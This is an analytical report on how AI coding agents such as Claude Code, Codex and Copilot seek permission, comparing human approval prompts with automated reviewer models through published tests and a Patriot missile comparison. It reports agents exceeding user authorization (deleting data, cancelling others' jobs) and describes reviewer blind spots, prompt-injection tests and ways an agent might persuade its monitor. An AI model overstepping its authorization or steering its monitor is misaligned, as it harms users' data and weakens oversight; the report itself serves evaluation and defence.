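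Some researchers are already building agents that learn this way. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that becomes less likely to ask about a file after five approvals of changes to it, and more cautious after denials. In the team's test, the agent also treated an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that the developer preferred fewer interruptions. Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate for Claude Code, so the agent would conclude that the average user prefers fewer interruptions, even if that user approves prompts without reading them.

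Hedwig has some protection against this. Its fixed rules apply no matter how often the developer clicks yes, and developers can withdraw a permission the agent has learned. In the test, Hedwig asked about all four changes that another AI model judged a cautious developer would have wanted to see. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written instructions, asked about two. But the team made up the developers' past decisions to fit a cautious or a permissive personality, so the test included nobody who approved requests because they were tired.

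The best evidence for learning from past choices comes from *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, in which Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people what personal data an imaginary assistant could share. People chose consistently in similar situations, and a model predicted their choices with 85% accuracy, compared with 67% when it had no record of their earlier decisions. However, the participants were not facing a release deadline, and what someone clicks may not reflect what they want. If a developer approves 97 of every 100 requests by reflex, a tool that always predicts "yes" will be 97% accurate but won't block any requests.

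### What would justify more autonomy

Wu, Wermke and colleagues also asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. In 66% of the 175 usable answers, developers asked for more reliable work. But in 59%, they asked for at least one of three other properties, which the researchers named after one respondent's wish for autonomy that is "bounded, observable and reversible". Limits on what agents can access or change (bounded) appeared in 34% of answers, a view of what agents are doing and why (observable) in 35%, and ways to contain or undo their mistakes (reversible) in 19%.

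When the researchers instead asked developers for the one thing they would fix or add, about as many named reliability, but far fewer named limits or visibility. Developers may care about limits and visibility mainly when they imagine supervising less, although a question that allows only one answer also leaves less room to mention them. Salerno and colleagues' respondents made similar requests, with 58% wanting lasting records of what agents did and 56% wanting finer control over permissions.

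The three properties protect against different failures. A boundary around the password file can prevent a leak that nobody could undo, and a backup can restore a deleted folder even if nobody saw the deletion. A log helps only if somebody reads it, and few respondents keep or check one. Boundaries and backups are likely to help developers who approve requests without close review more than better logs would.

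Wu, Wermke and colleagues offer several hypotheses, including that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows, and that previewing an action's effects would lead to better decisions. Salerno and colleagues propose that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. Neither team tested these ideas. A preview might make developers more confident without improving their decisions.

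## Tests comparing human approval with automated review

Surveys can show that developers skim permission prompts, but not how many dangerous commands they approve as a result. Anthropic tested this by planting one dangerous command among the prompts that each of 1,053 paid testers answered. The testers caught 13.6% of the planted commands, while Claude Code's automated review blocked 89% of them. This is strong evidence against relying on people who approve prompts by habit, but weaker evidence about careful developers working on their own projects. An independent test also found that the automated reviewer did much worse when requests were ambiguous.

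### How Claude Code's automated review decides

Many actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code first applies the user's saved rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require the user's approval. It then allows actions that only read information, along with most edits to files in the project folder. Anthropic reasons that users can inspect and undo project edits through the repository's history. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands and web requests.

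Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, but narrower ones still approve actions before the reviewer receives them. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, users can instead send almost every shell command to review, but each command then has to wait for a decision.

The review has two stages. In the first, a model answers only yes or no on whether to block an action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage examines the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. However, the second stage also cleared some actions that the first had correctly flagged, raising the miss rate on a separate set of 52 dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%.

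The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's proposed actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because the agent might use them to persuade it to approve a bad action. It also does not receive the output of earlier commands, because that output could include web page or file text written to manipulate the reviewer. As a result, the reviewer lacks some relevant facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks one from a list, the reviewer cannot check whose job it is, because it cannot see the list.

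Anthropic also tested giving the reviewer different information. Adding the agent's messages and the command output made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went too far. Given only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest of these but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

Some of the reviewer's rules, such as the one against sending private data to outsiders, apply whatever the user says. Others don't apply if the action falls under a listed exception or the user specifically requests it. A user can add a restriction in conversation, such as "don't push", and the reviewer will block matching actions. But Anthropic warns in its documentation that the restriction can be lost if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops the message that stated it.

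When the automated reviewer repeatedly blocks an agent's actions, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. This is a safeguard against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user doesn't want. If the user approves the prompted action, auto mode resumes. A user who approves by reflex would therefore cancel the safeguard just after the reviewer had blocked several actions.

### The 1,053 planted commands

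Anthropic hired professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Once per session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

Anthropic published the two totals and the number of disagreements. The other figures follow by subtraction:

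| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little to the reviewer. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the reviewer alone. To catch those six extra commands, the testers would have had to answer every prompt in all 1,053 sessions.

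Human approvers helped least where the automated reviewer failed. They caught 15% of the commands it blocked, but only 5% of those it missed (six of 116). If their errors had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the missed commands. Some commands probably looked harmless to both.

Testers blocked about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. The decline fits the laboratory work on vigilance, but it accounts for few of the misses. If testers had maintained their early rate throughout, they would still have blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands overall, compared with the actual 13.6%.

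Fatigue may not explain the whole decline either. Each tester saw one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Unless the vendor placed the commands at random, the late group may have included more people who approved prompts quickly and so reached their fiftieth sooner.

### Testers with nothing to lose

Anthropic commissioned this study of its own product and reported the results. The testers had no project of their own to protect and lost nothing by approving a bad command. Developers whose own files were at risk would have more reason to read the prompts. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

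Developers protecting their own work might catch more dangerous commands than the study's participants did, but even a fourfold increase would bring the rate to only 54%, too low to reverse the result. Automated review therefore probably beats inattentive human approval of obviously dangerous commands, though 13.6% is a poor estimate of what a typical user would catch.

The choice of commands also favored the automated reviewer. Recognizing a clearly dangerous command takes little knowledge of the project. In real work, users often know things the reviewer doesn't, such as which database customers depend on, but the study gave people no chance to use such knowledge.

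Anthropic does not say how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only nine, each used equally often, a reviewer that always missed the same one would score 89%. That score would reflect nine distinct judgments instead of 1,053.

A detection rate should also be reported with a false alarm rate, since a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic did not publish a false alarm rate for either the testers or the reviewer in this study. The earlier 0.4% figure suggests that the reviewer was not simply blocking everything, but it comes from an earlier version of the reviewer judging other actions. In a fairer test, developers would work on their own code while researchers planted both subtle and obvious dangers at random points and counted the harmless commands that the developers and the reviewer each refused.

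### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic avoided an artificial setting by comparing flagged sessions from real use. It found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The grading model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. "Serious" meant a severity of at least 7, such as deleting rows from a live database. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

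The comparison leaves out unflagged sessions, and the users it covers had chosen their own settings. Someone working on a live database might keep manual approval because a mistake would be serious. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if the approval prompts were preventing some of it.

Grading by a model could also bias the comparison. The reviewer might allow a harmful action because it wrongly treats a vague request as permission. A similar model grading the session might make the same mistake and record the harm as requested, leaving it out of auto mode's total. Human graders who did not know the permission setting would be a better check. Anthropic could also compare the same users before and after the default changed, using all their sessions instead of only the flagged ones.

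### Misses on real overreach and staged attacks

The 52 dangerous actions in Anthropic's March 2026 test came from real sessions in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. The full review missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

Anthropic found these actions because an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them later. The sample therefore omits actions that nobody noticed, and the automated reviewer might do worse on those. The sample also cannot be used to compare how much people and the reviewer catch, because Anthropic drew it partly from actions that people had refused.

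In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission for the action under review. A longer list of dangerous commands would not fix that. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed the benefits.

Because dangerous actions are rare, most blocks can be mistakes even at a 0.4% false-block rate. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 actions include ten dangerous ones. The reviewer would stop about eight of those and block about 40 harmless actions, so about five out of six blocks would be mistakes. Most of these mistakes only require a retry. But when repeated blocks cause the user to be prompted again, the reviewer will often have been wrong, and users may learn to approve these prompts as well.

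Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise bypass all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action. When the company announced the new default in August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The AI safety company Apollo Research tested the reviewer by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This suggests the improvement extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had seen. However, Apollo built the attacks to find failures, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use.

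Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains hostile instructions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models in bypass mode, so the reviewer had almost nothing to prevent.

The same test shows more clearly what a reviewer can add to OpenAI's Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex uses a separate agent to approve actions that would cross the boundary of its sandbox, an isolated area that limits what commands can reach. The attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.8% of the time with this review. Anthropic commissioned the comparison, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. Neither of these security tests included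 a group of people approving the actions.

### Ambiguous requests

The reviewer did far worse in an independent test reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper's benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. A typical request is to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when similar jobs belong to other people. The requests vary in how specific they are, how many targets they could cover and how much damage a mistake could do. Fixed rules determine which targets the agent may touch for each request.

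Across these tasks, Claude Code attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond the user's authorization. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 (81%). Some of the 115 were never reviewed, because Claude Code allows certain kinds of action without review, and those kinds made up 37% of the 253. Among the actions it did review, auto mode let through 64 of 91 unauthorized ones (70%) and blocked 22 of 69 authorized ones (32%).

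The reviewer was no more likely to block an unauthorized action (30%) than an authorized one (32%). The agent sometimes retried blocked commands one at a time, which inflated the number of false blocks. Even so, the reviewer showed little sign that it could tell the two kinds apart. When mistakes could do more damage, auto mode became more cautious but no more discerning. It missed fewer unauthorized actions (75% instead of 88%) but blocked far more authorized ones (35% instead of 9%).

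Auto mode also made little difference to the final results. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 38 with no checks. All of the net gain came from tasks that involved restarting services, where safe completions rose from 14 to 19 of 32. Ji and colleagues ran each request once, so an overall difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance.

The miss rates from the different tests measure different things:

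| Test of Claude Code's review | Dangerous or unauthorized actions | Missed | Harmless or authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted commands, August 2026 | 1,053 | 11% | Not published |
| Real overreach, March 2026 | 52 | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions |
| Synthetic data leaks, March 2026 | 1,000 | 5.7% | Not tested |
| AmPermBench, reviewed actions only | 91 | 70% | 32% |
| AmPermBench, all actions | 142 | 81% | 20% |

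Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their results directly with Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized targets side by side, while Anthropic collected cases of overreach from normal work. Their tasks were also synthetic, and another model judged the actions, although a person agreed with 44 of 50 of its judgments. The default reviewer has since changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, so current rates may differ.

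The automated reviewer does well when the command itself reveals the danger, but badly when the answer depends on who owns a job or what a vague phrase meant, which the user may know. AmPermBench had no human group, so nobody has shown that users would do better on it, but reading an approval prompt is most likely to be worthwhile when the request is ambiguous.

### Giving the reviewer more information

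A reviewer could make up for some of this missing knowledge by examining more evidence. Cursor's reviewer can open files in the project. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that whether a command to run a script is safe can depend on what the script contains. They tested the reviewer on 6,122 labeled actions from staff sessions and on synthetic dangerous cases, and they repeated cases to see whether its decision changed. If it allowed the same action six times and blocked it four times, the instructions were usually unclear.

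Cursor's reviewer rarely interrupts users. It blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and about 7% of chats in this mode have at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak give no miss rate, so these figures don't show how much harm the reviewer prevents. Opening files also exposes the reviewer to text that Anthropic deliberately keeps from its own reviewer.

Another approach, described in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), is to run commands in a sandbox and give the approving model a short report of their effects. In two examples, Claude Code's auto mode allowed a command that matched the user's request exactly but also did damage the user had not asked for. With the report, the approving model blocked both commands, and the agent used its reasons to finish the tasks safely.

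With the report of effects, the approving model took about three seconds per decision, roughly the same as without it, and the cost per task rose from $0.017 to $0.019. Two selected examples cannot show how often the report helps. But if the cost stays this low, the report could be added cheaply to approval prompts for humans too, since developers have trouble predicting what a command will do.

### The cost of another reviewer

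When an action needs two approvals, either reviewer can block it, which can stop more bad actions but also more good ones. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on models and safety filters, but did not test Claude Code's reviewer. In part of their test, the models judged 1,215 access requests from public examples, and the software that enforces such permissions supplied the correct answers.

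The best single model wrongly approved one of 448 forbidden requests and wrongly refused ten of 767 lawful ones. Adding a second reviewer removed the one wrong approval but refused another 171 lawful requests. Adding the best model to a weak one removed 260 of the weak model's 261 wrong approvals and refused only eight more lawful requests. The value of a second reviewer therefore depends on what the first one misses and how many good actions the second one refuses. In Anthropic's study, the testers would have stopped six more dangerous commands, but nobody knows how many harmless ones they would have refused.

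Jing and colleagues also found that a broken reviewer can look effective because it blocks many operations. In another part of the test, they kept each operation the same and changed only the evidence of permission. When they asked one small model for a detailed, structured answer, it failed to give a usable decision in 117 to 124 of 160 cases. The system blocked the operation in each of those cases, so forbidden requests rarely got through, but most lawful ones were blocked too. Enforcing the answer format made every decision usable, although some were still wrong.

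Claude Code blocks an action when the reviewer returns no verdict. This is a sensible default for safety, but a count of blocked actions should separate correct refusals from reviewer failures.

### Approval, review and advance rules in a simulated day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three permission systems in a study of 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same 18 actions, involving email, travel and purchases. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks.

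One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the user. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Permission system | People | Overreach blocked | Average prompts | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
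| Approval of every action | 34 | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Users' own advance rules | 35 | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The advance rules protected people least, mainly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision until the action came up. Participants in this group approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran automatically. None of the assigned tasks required private data, so "never" would have been the better rule for it, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

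The poor result for automated review was mostly due to human approval rather than the model. The model sent all seven overreaching actions to the user, along with three of the 11 actions that the tasks required. Users then approved 46% of the overreach. If the model had blocked these actions outright, as Claude Code's reviewer does, it would have stopped all the overreach but also three legitimate actions. The test included only seven overreaching actions, so catching all of them is weak evidence of how the model would do elsewhere.

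Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. "Overreach" meant anything outside the assigned task, including actions some participants may have welcomed, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Of the participants asked to approve each action, 88% allowed that call, but only 21% allowed the assistant to post publicly that the user was traveling. The advance-rules group showed a stronger sign of a problem, because its members had earlier answered questions about the same actions. In 56 cases, a member was asked to approve something they had said the assistant should never do, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

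People in all three groups felt highly in control, even though some of the systems protected them better than others. A survey showing that users feel in control is therefore poor evidence that a permission system works.

Yan's participants refused 60% of the overreaching actions when they approved every action, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. They saw only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, and should have refused more than a third of them. Anthropic's testers had to spot one command in a much longer series. The people, tasks and definitions also differed, so the two studies cannot show which difference mattered most. But they do suggest that poor performance with one kind of prompt does not reflect a fixed limit on human attention.

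The simulated day had no real consequences. Yan also later added participants to the advance-rules group without random assignment, although the result was similar among those assigned at random. After correction for multiple comparisons, the advance-rules group did significantly worse than the group that approved every action, but not significantly worse than the group with automated review.

### How many requests to send to a person

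Asking a person to approve more actions can make a system less safe if their attention is limited. Suppose a developer receives ten requests, five of them dangerous, and catches four of the dangerous ones. The tool then sends 90 more requests, one of them dangerous. If the extra work cuts the developer's detection rate from 80% to 50%, they catch only three of the six dangerous requests.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) explores this trade-off by simulating 125 agent actions, most of them difficult or dangerous. A model scores each action for risk, then either lets it run or sends it to a simulated person. The person makes no mistakes until the number of requests exceeds their capacity. Each further request lowers their reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. A person with a capacity of 25, for example, has a 98% chance of catching a dangerous action at the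 26th request and a 20% chance from the 65th onward.

| Requests handled before fatigue | Safest share to send to the person | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the person receives everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, the system was safest when the person received most of the actions but not all of them. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, so the simulation shows that extra requests can reduce safety, not that they do so for real developers. The safest share to send to the person would also change with the mix of actions, and about two-thirds of the simulated actions needed approval or a block.

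The safest share also depends on what counts as dangerous. Turan had a model judge the actions in three roles, and its judgments agreed only moderately across roles. In the cautious role, it labeled 45 of the 125 actions safe, and in the pragmatic role, 87. Real developers and their employers may disagree just as much about which actions should require a prompt.

Anthropic's testers do not fit the simulation well. Early in a session they caught about 17% of the dangerous commands, less than Turan's simulated person catches when fully exhausted. Sending such people fewer prompts would help little if they remained that inattentive, but much more if rarer, clearer prompts led them to read each one. A study could test this by giving some developers every request and others only the few that are hardest for the automated reviewer to judge.

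## How products and rules now set the default

Companies that sell coding agents have already had to decide how many requests to send to a person. Claude Code now sends very few by default. OpenAI and GitHub offer a similar automated reviewer, but their users or administrators have to turn it on. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons prescribes a default mode.

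### Claude Code's change of default in 2026

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as an optional preview. By default, Claude Code then asked for approval of every file write and shell command, a setting Anthropic called "purposefully conservative". On August 7, the company announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions would start in auto mode from August 14. Enterprise customers and people who used Claude through a cloud provider kept the old default for the time being so their administrators could review the change.

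Claude Code version 2.1.283 made auto mode the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described the new default on September 28, so the version was out by then. On October 22, Anthropic said it would also make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The evidence it published in August was specifically about Claude Code. People who use the other apps may be less able than developers to judge a shell command, which favors automated review, but they are also less likely to keep their work in a repository that can restore it.

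Sessions still start in Manual mode if the organization uses Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, or if auto mode doesn't support the chosen model. Anthropic can also turn auto mode off from its own servers, which makes new sessions start in Manual mode.

Anthropic set out to test whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". This is a sensible standard for a default, because defaults mostly affect people who never choose a setting. But some users who reviewed prompts carefully had never chosen a setting because the old default, Manual mode, suited them. Claude Code kept Manual mode for users who had saved it as a preference and asked them once whether to switch. Users who liked Manual mode but had never saved it got a notice at the start of their first auto mode session.

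### Users, administrators and project files

A terminal session uses the permission mode the user sets at startup. If the user doesn't set one, the session uses the mode in the settings files, or the built-in default if those don't specify one. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, when settings files conflict, an organization's managed settings override a project's file, which overrides the user's own file.

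An administrator can set a default without making it compulsory. If a company sets Manual mode as its default, developers can still switch to auto mode unless the administrator also disables it. Garner Health instead made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

Project files need stricter limits because a developer who downloads a repository also downloads its settings, which a malicious author could have written to loosen permissions. Claude Code therefore ignores a project file that requests auto or bypass mode. Soldani (2026) concludes in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that a repository cannot opt a user into either mode.

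This protection has a gap for auto mode. If a developer has saved Manual mode as a personal preference and opens a project whose file specifies auto mode, Claude Code ignores the file's setting, but according to Anthropic it then uses the built-in default instead of the developer's preference. The built-in default is now auto mode, so the session starts in auto mode unless a startup option or a managed setting takes precedence. The same fallback would have been cautious when the built-in default was Manual. A project file that specifies bypass mode still leads to Manual mode.

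The two modes also differ in how users leave them. In Manual mode, the prompt for a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so a tired user can stop most further prompts while answering one. Switching back takes one key combination, but the user has to remember to do it.

### Defaults in competing products

Other companies have chosen different defaults:

| Product | Runs unasked by default | Stops for a person by default | How a user widens permission |
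|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Reads, most project edits and whatever the automated reviewer allows | A few protected actions, and further actions after repeated blocks | Name a blocked action specifically, add an allow rule or start in bypass mode |
| OpenAI's Codex | Reads, edits and commands inside the project folder | Edits outside the folder and commands that need the network | Add a rule, turn on Auto-review or choose full access |
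| GitHub Copilot | Requests it recognizes as read-only | Other requests that the user hasn't already approved | Approve a tool for the session, or choose assisted permissions or "allow all" |

The Codex row follows OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as it stood in May 2026. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that by the end of August OpenAI had removed one shortcut for automatic operation and retired the "untrusted" setting, which made Codex ask before running any command outside a trusted set. In November, *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) still described an agent that runs commands within file and network limits the user controls.

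Codex's default depends mainly on where an action takes place. Inside the project folder, the agent can work without asking, and a sandbox enforces the boundary. OpenAI recommends this setting for folders under version control and a read-only setting for other folders. The sandbox also stops the agent from changing the repository's stored history, so users can recover committed versions even if the agent damages the current files. This doesn't protect uncommitted work.

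Copilot's default depends more on the type of action, and a user can loosen it more than they intended. In an example from GitHub's *Configure Copilot CLI*, the agent asks to delete one file. If the user approves the delete command for the rest of the session, Copilot can delete every file in the folder without asking again.

Copilot's automated review, called assisted permissions, became generally available on October 26, 2026. According to GitHub (2026), a language model approves clearly safe requests and sends the rest to the user. Claude Code, by contrast, normally blocks a doubtful action and leaves the agent to find another way. GitHub's approach makes better use of what the user knows, such as who owns a computing job, but it works only if people read the remaining prompts. In Yan's simulated day, a model sent every overreaching action to the user, and users approved 46% of them.

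Two other GitHub choices are cautious. VS Code shows a warning that users must confirm the first time they select assisted permissions, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, whereas Claude Code switches to auto mode without a confirmation. When Copilot proposes a code change from the cloud, a person must by default approve the automated workflows before they run on that change, because the workflows may have access to passwords. Repository administrators have been able to remove this step since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026).

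Cursor's default is closer to Claude Code's. By the summer of 2026, a Cursor employee was calling automated review "the current default". Gemini CLI, which Google released in 2025, initially asked for approval before changing files or running shell commands, and offered a "YOLO" option that approved everything.

In April 2026, Wang and colleagues found that all 21 agent products they examined involved people in security decisions. They took this as evidence that human participation was more reliable than a model's judgment. Anthropic changed its default four months later. Products had converged on human approval partly because few companies had yet released an alternative.

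### The commercial value of fewer interruptions

Vendors have a financial reason to prefer fewer permission prompts. Anthropic reports that, at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, people who use it submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). It also says that auto mode makes it more practical to leave its models running for hours. Customers who pay by usage pay more when the agent does more work. If an agent deletes a customer's database, the customer bears most of the loss, though the vendor's reputation may also suffer.

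The 25% figure is weak evidence of a benefit. The most productive developers may have been the first to adopt auto mode, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure the quality of the changes.

OpenAI has the same incentive. Trębacz and colleagues, who developed Codex's automated review, write that a team of agents "cannot halt production every few minutes". They also argue that approval prompts create security risks by leading users to grant agents full access. Both arguments can be true, but because both favor fewer prompts, a company has little reason to find out which matters more.

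OpenAI has nevertheless kept the user as the default reviewer for the public, while its own staff do most of their work in Codex's desktop app with Auto-review on. Anthropic gave up some revenue with its change by no longer charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers for the reviewer's extra computation. The vendors' incentives are a reason to test automated review independently, but they don't show that the published results are wrong.

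### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output.

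These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. They will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028. The National Law Review reported both new dates in July 2026.

The Act would cover few of the systems compared here. It exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, so Patriot is outside its scope. Ordinary coding isn't on its list of high-risk uses, though a coding agent might qualify if a company used it to help run something like a power grid safely.

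Where Article 14 applies, it leaves open whether a system should by default ask for approval or act until somebody stops it. Either could satisfy the requirement that a person can intervene. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist, where normally nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it.

The Berlin training experiments suggest that awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy on its own. The Act separately requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This duty may help more, and it would rule out the "warm body" that Hawley says was enough to satisfy the Army's requirement for human control.

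### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require them to approve every shot.

The directive distinguishes weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected from weapons that select targets themselves but allow an operator to step in. Patriot's two firing modes fit these categories fairly well. Senior officials must normally approve weapons in the second category before development and again before fielding. But the directive exempts supervised systems that defend occupied bases or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. Patriot crews used automatic mode against ballistic missiles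 for the same reason.

The directive comes closest to setting a default in its rule on lost communications. If a weapon that depends on an operator's selection loses contact with that operator, it must not start choosing new targets by itself. The rule doesn't set which mode a crew should start in. It also wouldn't have affected the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado, because that battery had lost contact with its headquarters while its operators were still at their consoles.

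Other provisions of the directive address the failures of 2003 more directly. They require realistic testing, adequate training, clear feedback about a system's status, and clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. A display that made the firing mode obvious might have prevented the order that launched the missiles at the F/A-18. But commanders still decide which mode to use.

### Patriot and coding agents compared point by point

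The case for asking a person first depends on conditions that differ greatly between a missile battery and a coding agent:

| Condition | Patriot in 2003 | Coding agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Seconds to about a minute | Often hours before an action, but only seconds once a deletion has started |
| Reversibility | None after impact | Good for saved project files, poor for live data without a backup |
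| Number of decisions | 11 engagements by US units in the war | Dozens or hundreds of possible prompts per developer per day |
| Mistaken share | 2 of 11 engagements (18%) | About 1% of reviewed requests in one OpenAI sample |
| Operator training | Eight or nine months, mostly set procedures | None required, though many users know their project well |
| Second check | IFF, headquarters and the operator, with gaps in each | A second model, a sandbox or both |

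Timing gives a stronger reason to require consent for a coding agent than for Patriot. The agent can usually wait for approval before a dangerous action, but the user often can't stop the action once it starts, as in the nine-second PocketOS deletion.

An agent's actions vary more in how reversible they are than missile launches do. Git can restore a committed file, but Soldani warns that it doesn't cover external databases. Claude Code's undo function doesn't track files that only shell commands have changed. This variation is another argument against using one permission setting for a whole session.

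The strongest argument against asking people to approve every action is the number of decisions they would have to make. Patriot crews fired too rarely to tire of approving shots, but a developer using an AI agent may answer more approval prompts in a morning than all the Patriot crews did in the war.

The base rate of harm supports the same conclusion. In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 agent actions, 720 would have required approval, and the automated reviewer denied seven of those. If those denials were all correct and the reviewer missed nothing, a person who caught half of the bad requests would read about 206 requests for each one they stopped. A Patriot operator who caught half of the mistaken engagements would have stopped one for every 11 decisions. The comparison is rough because the seven denials are a model's judgments, while the two shootdowns are confirmed mistakes.

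The training of Patriot crews and developers is hard to compare. Patriot crews knew their procedures but had little practice at recognizing when the system's labels were wrong. Developers get no required training in supervising agents, but they may know that a folder called "old" is still in use, which neither the agent nor its reviewer can tell from the name. This advantage shrinks when someone uses an agent on an unfamiliar project, as more people probably will when auto mode becomes the default in general-purpose apps.

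A second check is useful only to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. The matching reports in the F/A-18 case may have come from a single fault. Claude Code's agent and its reviewer are both Claude models, so they may miss the same errors, even though the reviewer isn't given the agent's explanations. Codex adds a different kind of check, a sandbox that limits what a command can reach regardless of how either model judges it.

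### More operator control and fewer approvals

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board called for more operator control over Patriot. In 2026 Anthropic removed most of the approvals that had given Claude Code's users control. Both decisions respond to the same problem, a person who is formally in charge but accepts whatever the machine proposes.

The Board accepted automatic operation against heavy missile attacks, so its objection in 2003 depended on volume and base rates, as does the case for automated review. Asking a person about each request gives little real control when requests are numerous and nearly all harmless, but a person can do much more when requests are few and often wrong.

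Automated review could put developers in the second situation. In OpenAI's sample, the agent found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user saw three requests instead of 720. Many such requests would be false alarms, but in the earlier example based on Anthropic's March test, about one blocked action in six was dangerous. That rate is close to Patriot's 18% and high enough to make each request worth reading.

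The two approaches do conflict over actions that the reviewer wrongly allows. The user never sees these actions, and the independent test by Ji and colleagues suggests they are common when a request is ambiguous. The Board wanted people to take part in choosing targets. For an agent, that would mean settling what the user meant before acting. But according to Anthropic, auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although the agent still asks when the user's instructions clearly depend on it. An agent that asked "Only the local branches?" would resolve an ambiguity that neither the reviewer nor a permission prompt handles well.

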